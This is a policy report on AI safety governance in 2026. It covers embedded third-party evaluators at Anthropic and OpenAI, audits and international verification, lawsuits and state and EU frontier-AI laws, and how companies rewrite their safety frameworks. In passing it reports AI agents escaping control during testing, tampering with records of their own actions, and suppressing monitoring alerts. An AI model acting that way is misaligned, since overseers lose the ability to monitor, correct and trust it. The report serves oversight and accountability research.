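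Critics doubt that companies will act on what their auditors find. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only "robust legal liability, regulation" and a change in the race between developers would reduce the dangers, because the public bears the harm from unsafe decisions. His objection applies even if the audits are honest. A board could learn from an excellent audit that fixing a fault will take four months, and decide to leave it unfixed because of what competitors are about to release.

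The accord is therefore most useful where a company would want to fix the problem if it knew about it, such as when its agents attack other firms and expose it to lawsuits. It does much less where delay would hurt the company more than the danger would. Outsiders will struggle to tell which case applies until the company publishes at least a summary of its auditor's findings.

### Evaluators inside the companies

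Some outsiders have already seen more than the accord requires. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving third-party evaluators continuing, "employee-like" access, and in October six METR staff began working in its offices. They have company equipment and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents this as a way to be accountable for safety decisions without publishing secrets that could help criminals or competitors. Anthropic can require METR to redact sensitive information, but *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that it can't veto METR's conclusions.

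OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised similar access the same month. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo studies whether models scheme against their developers, Transluce builds tools for examining model behaviour, and Goodfire analyses models' internal workings. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

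The terms differ a good deal in detail.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six staff | Six weeks from early December | Six staff for four months |
| Access | Employee-like, with internal tools | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, and selected safety tests; OpenAI decides on any further requests | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
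| Limits on publication | Redaction of non-public information | Redaction of non-public information; no results about internal-only models | Redaction of confidential information, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable; no use of staff conversations unless OpenAI confirms the facts or Apollo establishes them independently |
| What the evaluator may disclose about the limits | That Anthropic redacted material, and whether findings depended on it | Which requests OpenAI refused, and how this affected the conclusions | How redactions and refused confirmations affected the conclusions |

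Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI also approves which Transluce staff take part and can screen them for conflicts of interest as well as security. But the board's Safety and Security Committee receives Transluce's full, unredacted findings, and Transluce can take complaints directly to the committee. Transluce accepts no payment.

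The ban on publishing results about internal-only models matters more than the redactions, because an internal-only model caused most of the damage in July. If Transluce found something equally alarming in such a model, it could tell the committee but not the public.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the four assessors are credible and their projects valuable. He accepts that the arrangement plausibly meets the accord but concludes that it falls short of Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) likewise found the programme much more restrictive than "employee level" access.

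Within weeks, Apollo complained that OpenAI was limiting their pilot. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had described a study of training, testing and internal use, which would look for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them. But Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI had interpreted the scope as "one part of one model's training", according to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026). OpenAI called that a mischaracterisation. Other researchers warned that the limits could leave Apollo unable to reach a definite finding, as EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports. Either way, OpenAI would still meet the accord's December deadline, which requires only that it hire an auditor.

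METR's work at Anthropic is the best evidence so far of what embedded evaluators can find. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on its first report for eleven weeks from August, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models.

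METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out alongside it. METR agreed with the company that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating research. It is hard for reviewers without inside access to raise this kind of disagreement, because it depends on figures that Anthropic hadn't published.

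But readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing, but they can't check whether METR drew the right conclusion from what it saw.

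Before METR published any of this, Gyges (2026) had argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it was not. Some METR staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, as METR acknowledges, and they work in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that rules for accountants would disqualify many of these METR staff. METR also has few staff, and Anthropic could end its access at any time. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but banks can't remove those supervisors.

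METR's November reports weaken the first of these objections, since an evaluator afraid of upsetting its friends would probably not have questioned the company's account of its own threshold. The reports do not address the last objection. Anthropic's criteria for independence include holding no equity in the company under evaluation, which addresses financial conflicts of interest, but only a law or a contract that the company cannot cancel would give METR authority of its own.

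Whether this work counts as auditing is also debatable. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, an older post, explains that METR had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. An auditor compares conduct with a fixed standard, whereas METR was investigating an open question about the speed of research. Cotra (2026), who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, thinks in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is too early to talk of auditing for loss of control, because companies' claims about it are too imprecise to confirm or refute. She wants evaluators to produce and publish evidence first. Competitors could then copy methods that work, scientists outside the industry could argue about standards, and everyone could see which evaluators were good.

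### Why an audit at home does not reassure a government abroad

On 27 November 2026 a committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic about the redactions in METR's report. Pip White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that Anthropic could not supply the unredacted report or the missing information. White said the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers, but accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

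A Chinese official would get less information than a British one, because Britain is an American ally whose own institute works with Anthropic on the safety of its models. Rival governments also have developers of their own who would benefit from the secrets, so Anthropic has the strongest reason to redact what it shows the readers who most need convincing.

A foreign government has further reasons to doubt an audit under the White House accord. An American company picks the auditor, that company's directors read the report, and an intelligence chief runs the task force that set the deadlines. Chinese officials might suspect that the American government would tolerate a breach that helped the United States stay ahead. American officials would have similar doubts about a clean report on DeepSeek from a laboratory in Shanghai. An audit of six companies also can't show that the American government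 has no secret model elsewhere.

Some invented figures show how much these doubts matter. Suppose a rival gives an even chance that a company is keeping its promise, and believes that the auditor would approve 90% of companies that keep theirs and 30% of those that don't. After a favourable report, the chance rises to

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.3) = 75%.

That is above the two-thirds chance that a developer needed in the assurance problem before it would hold back too. If the rival thinks the auditor would approve 80% of the companies that break their promises, the same report raises the chance to only 53%, and the rival races. The rival's decision depends on its opinion of the auditor, even if the audit was equally thorough in both cases.

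International verification tries to solve this by letting the doubtful party inspect for itself while seeing as little as possible. Under the 1987 treaty banning American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, each country kept inspectors permanently at the gates of one of the other's missile plants. The Americans at Votkinsk, in Russia, could measure vehicles leaving the plant and X-ray missile canisters to check that the missiles inside were of a permitted type. They did not need to see the workshops or learn how the missiles worked. They worked for their own government, so the Soviet Union could not edit their reports.

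For AI, two governments would first have to agree on what they were checking, such as whether a company runs a named test before release. They would also need to share the test procedure and let each other's experts watch the test or run it themselves, while the model stayed on the company's machines. Both governments would have to receive the results without the company's edits.

The inspectors would then need to know that the company uses the model they tested. The company could give them a cryptographic fingerprint of the model's weights, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the weights but doesn't reveal them. By later recomputing the fingerprint from the model in use, the inspectors could detect a substitution. But companies update their models often, so the governments would have to agree on which changes require a new test.

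Fingerprints can't reveal a second model that the company never declared. To look for one, inspectors would need records of large data centres, such as how many advanced chips each one held and what those chips were running, and some way to confirm that no large data centre had been left out. Those records are among the secrets companies and armed forces guard most closely. A government could accept every other measure on the list and still refuse this one.

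Jointly testing open-weight models, as the international network did in its first two exercises, requires far less. An American and a Chinese institute could run an agreed procedure on the same model weights and learn how much their measurements differ when neither side has anything to hide.

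## What gives a voluntary commitment legal force

An auditor who finds a broken promise can do little unless somebody has the power to make the company answer for it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) applies a test of accountability from political theory with three conditions: outsiders can observe the conduct, a competent body can demand that the company justify it, and that body can impose consequences. Rost compared six ways of governing AI, from sentencing software in American courts to frontier companies' pledges, and considered the pledges the weakest in institutional design. He acknowledges that his ratings are one analyst's judgment, but those on the last two conditions are hard to dispute. Neither the Seoul commitments nor the White House accord created a body that can summon a company or fine it. Any such power comes from domestic law, some of which is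 much older than the pledges.

### Why no state can sue on a pledge

The Seoul commitments are promises by companies, so they are not a treaty, which is an agreement between states under international law. Britain and South Korea announced the commitments, but that did not make either country a party to them.

In 1952, the International Court of Justice rejected Britain's claim that an oil concession between Iran and the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company was also a treaty between the British and Iranian governments. Iran had signed the concession in 1933, after the League of Nations helped to settle a dispute between the two countries, and Britain made its claim after Iran nationalised its oil industry. The court held that the concession was a contract between a government and a foreign company, and that Britain was not a party to it. A state complaining that xAI had ignored the Seoul commitments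 would have a weaker claim than Britain's, because it could show a court only a text on a government website, not a signed contract.

A state can legally bind itself by a public promise. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France had done so by announcing that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. But that rule applies only when a state intends to be bound, and the declarations from Bletchley, Seoul and Paris mostly commit governments to cooperate and explore, which leaves a court little to enforce.

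A state harmed by a model might have a claim against the developer's home state, because states must not knowingly let people use their territory to injure other states. The claim would rest on that general duty, and the developer's pledge would at most help to show which precautions were feasible.

### False statements about safety

A company that tells the public it has tested its models must be telling the truth, even though no general rule of consumer law requires it to test them. Under US federal law, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces this rule, does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

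The FTC has already used the rule to enforce a voluntary international arrangement. Under the Safe Harbor framework of 2000, American companies could receive Europeans' personal data if they publicly declared that they followed a set of privacy principles. Joining was voluntary, but a company that declared it followed the principles and then ignored them had deceived the public. In 2011 Google settled FTC charges that it had broken the principles when it launched its social network Buzz, and it agreed to twenty years of outside privacy audits.

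The FTC's enforcement of Safe Harbor is a close precedent for the Seoul commitments, since a government enforced a promise that its own company had made largely for the benefit of people abroad. Similar enforcement would be harder under Seoul because signatories do not certify their compliance. Safe Harbor companies did so to the US Commerce Department every year, which gave the FTC a dated statement to check.

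The wording of a promise matters to both courts and rivals because a specific claim, such as "an outside group tested this model before release," can be checked. Judges usually treat "safety is our priority" as puffery, a boast too vague for anyone to rely on, and a promise to involve outsiders "as appropriate" carries almost as little legal risk for the company. The White House accord is not binding, but a signatory that tells customers it has hired an independent auditor has made a factual claim that a consumer regulator could check.

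California is now testing this approach on a frontier developer. On 16 November 2026, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's public nuisance law and its unfair competition law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, but that it had missed or ignored signs that agents were escaping and had broken its own internal policies. He also says OpenAI admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

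According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), California wants a judge to order changes in how OpenAI works and to make it give up profits from practices the state calls risky. OpenAI replied that it was being singled out for a problem every major laboratory had found, and pointed to its published reports and strengthened safeguards.

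No court has ruled on these allegations. If Bonta proves them, it won't matter that the Seoul commitments are voluntary, because the deception claim is based on the difference between what OpenAI told the public and what it did. The nuisance claim doesn't depend on any statement, so a company couldn't avoid it by promising less.

The state can also demand evidence that voluntary evaluators can only request. California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The subpoena has produced little so far. Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications, while the company maintains that it has cooperated constructively. He is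 also "looking very closely" at Anthropic, according to Cheng's *Rob Bonta* (2026).

In November 2026 four non-profits filed a different kind of case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) bases much of its argument on the companies' own warnings. It quotes Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that AI goes "really, really badly", and Anthropic's warning to investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

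Private plaintiffs under this law, unlike the attorney general, have to show that they lost money or property, so the case could fail before a judge considers how dangerous the models are. The case also gives companies a reason to keep their estimates private. Executives will be slower to give frank warnings if these become evidence against their companies, and governments rely on such warnings.

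A company can also sign a binding promise with a regulator in exchange for something it wants. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises reporting by Politico, describes an agreement that Bonta obtained when he cleared OpenAI's corporate restructuring in 2025. The agreement's security commitments include an internal committee that reviews each model. California had leverage because OpenAI needed its approval, whereas a summit host has nothing similar to offer or withhold.

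### What changes when a developer's shares are traded

Anthropic's shares have traded publicly since 19 November 2026, so many more people can now sue over a false statement. Under the main American rule against securities fraud, an investor must prove that the company knowingly or recklessly made a false or misleading statement about something that matters to investors. The investor must also have relied on the statement in buying or selling shares and lost money because of it.

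The rule against securities fraud covers private companies too, but they have few investors, and each would have to prove that they relied on a particular statement. Once a company's shares trade on an efficient market, courts presume that the price reflects what the company has told the public. Thousands of buyers can then sue together, even though hardly any of them will have read its safety framework. The law is stricter about the registration statement, which a company files to sell its shares. The company is liable for any material falsehood in it, even an honest mistake.

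Shareholders' claims over a false statement can be far larger than a regulator's fine. If a company worth $1 trillion loses 2% of its value when a statement about its testing turns out to be false, its shareholders lose $20 billion. Only those who bought shares between the false statement and the correction could claim, but even a small part of that $20 billion would add a good deal to L, the loss from breaking a promise.

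Similar claims have gone to court in other industries. In 2022, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued the mining company Vale, alleging that it had misled investors about the safety of its dams, partly through its sustainability reports. One of the dams had later collapsed in Brazil, killing 270 people. Vale paid $55.9 million to settle.

The SEC's case against the software company SolarWinds is closer to AI, because it concerned a detailed security statement written for customers on the company's website. A frontier safety framework is also a detailed document on a company's website, written mainly for people other than investors. In 2024 a judge allowed the claim about the security statement to go ahead but dismissed most of the others, including those based on vaguer blog posts and press releases. The SEC dropped the case in 2025, before the claim went to trial.

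Securities law may nevertheless make promises weaker. It gives a listed company some protection for statements about the future if they come with meaningful warnings, although not for those in its initial offering. This protection could cover "We would delay a release if our safeguards were inadequate", but not "We test every model for dangerous capabilities", which is roughly what Amodei told the Security Council, because that statement is about the present. A cautious lawyer will therefore prefer the first kind of statement and add several warnings to it.

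The law also protects investors, not the public. If a company misdescribes its safeguards against biological weapons and the share price doesn't move when the truth comes out, shareholders have no loss to claim, however dangerous the model was.

### California's SB 53

California went further and made the safety framework itself compulsory. In the findings that open the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), lawmakers noted that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks as best practice, but that not all reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. The findings are evidence that the voluntary practice shaped the law, but not that the summit did, since they don't mention Seoul.

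The law, in force since 1 January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. Its heavier duties apply to large developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. In its framework, a large developer must describe its approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of unreleased weights, and the risks from models that only its own staff use.

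By the time it releases each new frontier model, a large developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the role of third-party evaluators. Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro was defensible under the Seoul commitments, but it would have missed a legal deadline under SB 53 if the model was large enough for the law to cover.

Two provisions turn promises into legal duties. A large developer must comply with its own framework, and it must not make materially false or misleading statements about that compliance. The second provision exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, both for breaking the framework and for failing to publish it.

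The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small for the companies concerned, at 0.2% of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer. A company that expected to earn $50 million by releasing a model two weeks early would still gain $49 million after paying the maximum for one violation. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million. According to the California Legislature, lawmakers made other concessions too, removing contractors from the whistleblower protections and making risk assessments of internally used models confidential instead of public.

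The Hugging Face attack shows how narrow some of the definitions are. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But most of the listed kinds of incident count only if someone was hurt or the harm was catastrophic, which the law defines as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in property damage. The July attack killed nobody, and no public estimate of the damage approaches $1 billion.

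The remaining category is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The agents that tampered with records of their own actions might qualify, and so might the internally deployed agents that OpenAI said in October had suppressed monitoring alerts. Lawyers could argue at length over whether the increase in risk was material, which may be one reason Bonta's complaint puts unfair competition and nuisance on its first page.

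SB 53 has also changed the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking both its own framework and SB 53, because violating the framework would also violate the statute. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". The dispute still depends on the meaning of one ambiguous phrase in the framework. Before 2026 OpenAI had the final say on that meaning, but now a judge could decide it.

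Employees may be the most useful part of the enforcement system. The law bars developers from punishing covered employees who tell the attorney general about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns. Some OpenAI staff were worried about the company's agents weeks before the attack. Outsiders couldn't have known that, and a protected report is one of the few ways a regulator could have learned it in time.

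### New York, Illinois and the federal challenge

Governor Gavin Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Two states have followed so far. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes Illinois as the third state with a frontier AI law covering safety frameworks and incident reports.

New York passed the RAISE Act and then rewrote it to match California's law. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025, she objected that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

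New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to "implement, publish, and adhere to" a framework, according to Davis Polk, an American law firm. Its revenue test is the same as California's. Under the amendments, a first violation will cost a company at most $1 million and a later one at most $3 million, a tenth of what the original bill allowed, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely*. New York will be stricter than California in some respects. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and that a new office in the state's financial regulator will be able to write detailed rules.

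The Trump administration wants one light national standard instead of separate state AI laws. An executive order of 11 December 2025 directed federal agencies to challenge state laws that conflict with this goal, according to a law-firm article that Mondaq republished. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so the agencies have to persuade a court or Congress to override it.

Two draft bills in Congress would override state AI laws. The bipartisan House draft would do so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Senate draft, which Stan (2026) describes in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, would also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. That would be a much stronger check than anything in SB 53, which gives no official the power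 to stop a release. Congress had passed neither draft when it broke for the midterm elections, and News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) found little interest in acting quickly.

Companies could also challenge these laws in court. xAI has challenged a different Californian statute, which requires developers to summarise their training data, on the grounds that it compels speech and takes trade secrets. Sokhansanj, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, thinks companies could use the same arguments against other transparency laws. SB 53 is somewhat better protected against the trade secrets argument, because it lets developers redact trade secrets if they describe and justify each redaction.

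### The European code and the law behind it

In the European Union, companies can choose whether to sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, but the AI Act's duties bind them either way. Under the Act, companies that supply the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. A company that signs the code and follows it can use that to show compliance, while one that doesn't sign has to convince the regulator in some other way.

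The code's safety and security chapter has ten commitments, most of which resemble those in the Seoul text. The company writes a framework, identifies and analyses risks, decides whether they are acceptable, applies safeguards, secures the model and assigns responsibility within the firm. It must consider four dangers in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; loss of control; and harmful manipulation of people.

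The code also goes beyond the Seoul commitments. Before putting a model on the market, the company gives the European Commission's AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards. It generally has to use independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find a qualified evaluator. Deadlines for reporting serious incidents range from two days, for major disruption of critical infrastructure, to fifteen days.

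Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the first to sign the code in August 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, but the Act still applies to its models.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, and order a company to restrict a model or take it off the market. It can fine a company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the limit is €600 million, compared with $1 million in California.

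The first test may come from the agent incidents. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, and Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both, possibly that month. The companies may have a good defence, because the Act largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and OpenAI attributed most of the July attack to a research model that it never meant to release. If that argument succeeds, the strongest of these laws won't cover the stage of development where the worst known failure happened. SB 53 is much weaker, but it explicitly covers internal use.

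South Korea, which co-hosted the Seoul summit, has a lighter law. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations to identify, assess and reduce risks over the model's life, set up a system for handling incidents, and submit the results to the science ministry. They don't have to publish a framework. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government said it would impose no fines for at least the first year.

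### One promise through five texts

Seoul signatories promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and explain them. Lawmakers kept only parts of that promise.

| Text | What the company must do about thresholds | Who sees them | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Set the level at which severe risks become intolerable | The public, with exceptions for sensitive details | None |
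| SB 53 | Describe how it defines and assesses thresholds for catastrophic capabilities, and follow that description | The public, with redactions | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as in California | The public | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU code | Define measurable risk tiers and decide whether each risk is acceptable | The AI Office in full; the public in summary, where that helps to assess or reduce risk | 3% of turnover or €15 million, under the AI Act |
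| South Korea's AI Basic Act | No threshold; assess and reduce risks | The ministry | About $20,000 |

California's law omits Seoul's term "intolerable", so a company can comply by publishing and following a threshold that triggers only another round of tests. The European code keeps the idea by allowing a signatory to continue developing, selling or using a model only if it judges the risk acceptable. This turns Seoul's commitment IV into a rule that a regulator can enforce, although the company still makes the first judgment about the risk.

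Companies must disclose more to Europe's regulator than to the public in California, but California requires them to publish more than Europe does. A foreign government trying to find out where an American company has set its thresholds will therefore learn more from the Californian document.

### One document for several laws

All of these laws except South Korea's require a framework, so a company can write a single framework and use it in California, New York and the EU. OpenAI came close to doing this with the compliance document it added to its framework in May 2026.

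A company in this position will often adopt the strictest version of each rule everywhere. Running one incident desk that can report within two days is simpler than running three with different deadlines, and a model tested for the AI Office doesn't need a second set of tests for California. Governments that never negotiated with one another then get similar conduct from the same firm.

SB 53 could give some force even to agreements that the United States has not joined. A large developer's framework must describe how it approaches incorporating "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". If the signatories of the Paris declaration finish their common framework for evaluating models and it becomes a recognised standard, companies in California will have to explain how they deal with it. They could choose not to use it, but they would have to publish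 that choice. This would also apply to Google and Meta, which weren't on the list of Paris signatories.

The European and Californian requirements overlap only partly. A framework written only for California could leave out manipulation, which the European code covers, and California excludes risks from information that people can easily find elsewhere. Using one document for both also creates legal risk, because a candid paragraph written for European regulators can become evidence in a California case. Companies may respond by publishing a common framework with little detail and putting the rest in confidential reports, which would satisfy each regulator and tell rivals very little.

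The method also has limited effect on Chinese companies. SB 53's definition of a developer doesn't depend on where the company is based, but California would struggle to collect a penalty from a firm with no assets in the state. A Chinese company that sells its models in Europe has more reason to comply with EU rules, since the Commission can restrict its access to that market.

The main objection to requiring developers by law to follow their own frameworks is that the legislature leaves the hardest decisions to the companies it regulates. Stelling and colleagues gave the frameworks on which California built its law, SB 53, a median score of 18%. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lawmakers weakened SB 53 after industry lobbying.

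The law may also discourage companies from making strong promises. A company can face a $1 million penalty for breaking a promise in its framework, but none for leaving the promise out. It can also delete a promise, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to weaken its promise to pause would be lawful on those terms.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends the arrangement on the grounds that companies hold much of the technical knowledge and that SB 53 will produce the evidence for better rules. It calls the law a "critical first step" and recommends that California strengthen outside assessment and get enough information about serious incidents. One of its writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers OpenAI, both of which the law regulates, but the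 argument about knowledge is sound, because no legislator in 2025 could have written a good numerical threshold for a model's help with a pathogen.

That justifies letting companies set the numbers for their thresholds, but not letting them decide whether a threshold has any consequence. The European code shows that a regulator can require consequences without setting the numbers. New York may be able to do something similar, since its new office could write rules on how specific a framework must be without going back to the legislature.

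## Why voluntary commitments weaken under competition

California can fine a large developer for breaking the framework the developer wrote, but it can't stop the company from writing an easier one. Competition gives the company a reason to do so. Constantin reports that the monitoring OpenAI introduced after the Hugging Face attack adds about 20% overhead in computing power. A competitor with the same chips could use that computing power to train its next model.

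### How companies rewrite their promises

Companies can change their frameworks without outside approval. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists eight revisions since 2023. The table compares some of them with OpenAI's April 2025 revision.

| Company and date | Before | After | Company's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Full tests after at most three months of improvements to a model | Full tests after at most six months | Frequent rounds had crowded out thorough ones |
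| Anthropic, March 2025 | Define the tests for the next safety level by the time a model reaches the current one | Reconsider all thresholds whenever safeguards go up a level | Dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Release a model only if its risk with safeguards is "medium" or lower | Release a "High" model once safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk | Stronger models need more planning |
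| Anthropic, May 2025 | Protect weights against insiders, except the most sophisticated ones working for a state | No need to stop any sophisticated insider | Few employees could steal a model, so they add little risk |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | No training or release without adequate safeguards, whatever rivals do | A promise to delay only in certain competitive situations | Stopping alone might leave the world less safe |

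OpenAI's change was smaller than it looks in the table. Under the 2023 rule, the company already scored models with their safeguards in place, so a dangerous model with good filters could have passed as "medium". Fortune (2025) reported a different complaint, that OpenAI had made testing for the spread of disinformation optional.

Companies mostly attribute their revisions to what they have learned. Anthropic found its thresholds "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". By early 2026 its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but a pass didn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still unclear, partly because more powerful models appear before such a study can finish. OpenAI said in 2025 that, until then, its models' "own limitations have given us confidence" that they were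 safe to deploy. So its first framework had constrained it little, because no model had been dangerous enough to hold back.

The timing of a revision can make even a good reason for it hard to believe. Anthropic narrowed its rule on insiders on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the ASL-3 standard. Its reasoning may well be right, since someone who wants help with a weapon is more likely to jailbreak the public model than to steal the weights. But outsiders can't tell whether the company changed the rule because it had learned something that month or because it couldn't meet the old rule in time. A notice period of, say, six months before a weaker rule takes effect would keep a company from loosening a rule to fit a model it had already built.

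Changes of definition are even harder to judge. Anthropic rewrote its threshold for automating AI research in April 2026 and again in July. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles its pace for reasons that probably include automation. Suppose AI tools keep a developer's progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed to half its usual rate. The tools have doubled its pace compared with what it would have been, but the developer has not crossed the July threshold because its progress has not sped up. Anthropic argues that a steady trend is likely to continue rather than accelerate. That is defensible given the danger it has in mind, runaway self-improvement, but a company could come to rely on AI for half its progress without triggering any new safeguard.

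Companies can also add duties when they revise their commitments. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* credits the 2025 version with covering the risk of misaligned models inside the company. But it concludes that the document "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI doesn't specify how sure it must be that its safeguards work.

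OpenAI also passed up a convenient chance to rewrite a threshold. It was already revising its framework when it placed Astra at the top level for cyberattack under the existing text. OpenAI had never placed a model at that level before, and doing so meant it had to add stronger safeguards before release.

### Clauses that depend on rivals

Some voluntary commitments now state when a developer may relax them. Fortune reported that critics of OpenAI's 2025 revision focused on a clause about competitors. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. It would first confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards would also have to stay more protective than the competitor's.

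The last condition means that two developers with this clause can't push each other into lowering safeguards, because each would have to keep its safeguards stronger than the other's. A third developer without the clause has to lower its safeguards first. The condition about overall risk is weaker than it sounds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first unsafe release adds 900 expected deaths. Most people who want the dangerous help then have it, so a second release adds only 20. The second company can truthfully say that it has barely changed the risk, and so can the third, but together they have removed any pressure on the first company to withdraw its model.

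The October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy also allowed for lower safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without safeguards. In February 2026 the company rebuilt its whole policy around this problem, separating what it plans to do regardless of anyone else from what it recommends for the industry. It writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic argues that if one developer stopped while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", but concedes that this has not happened yet.

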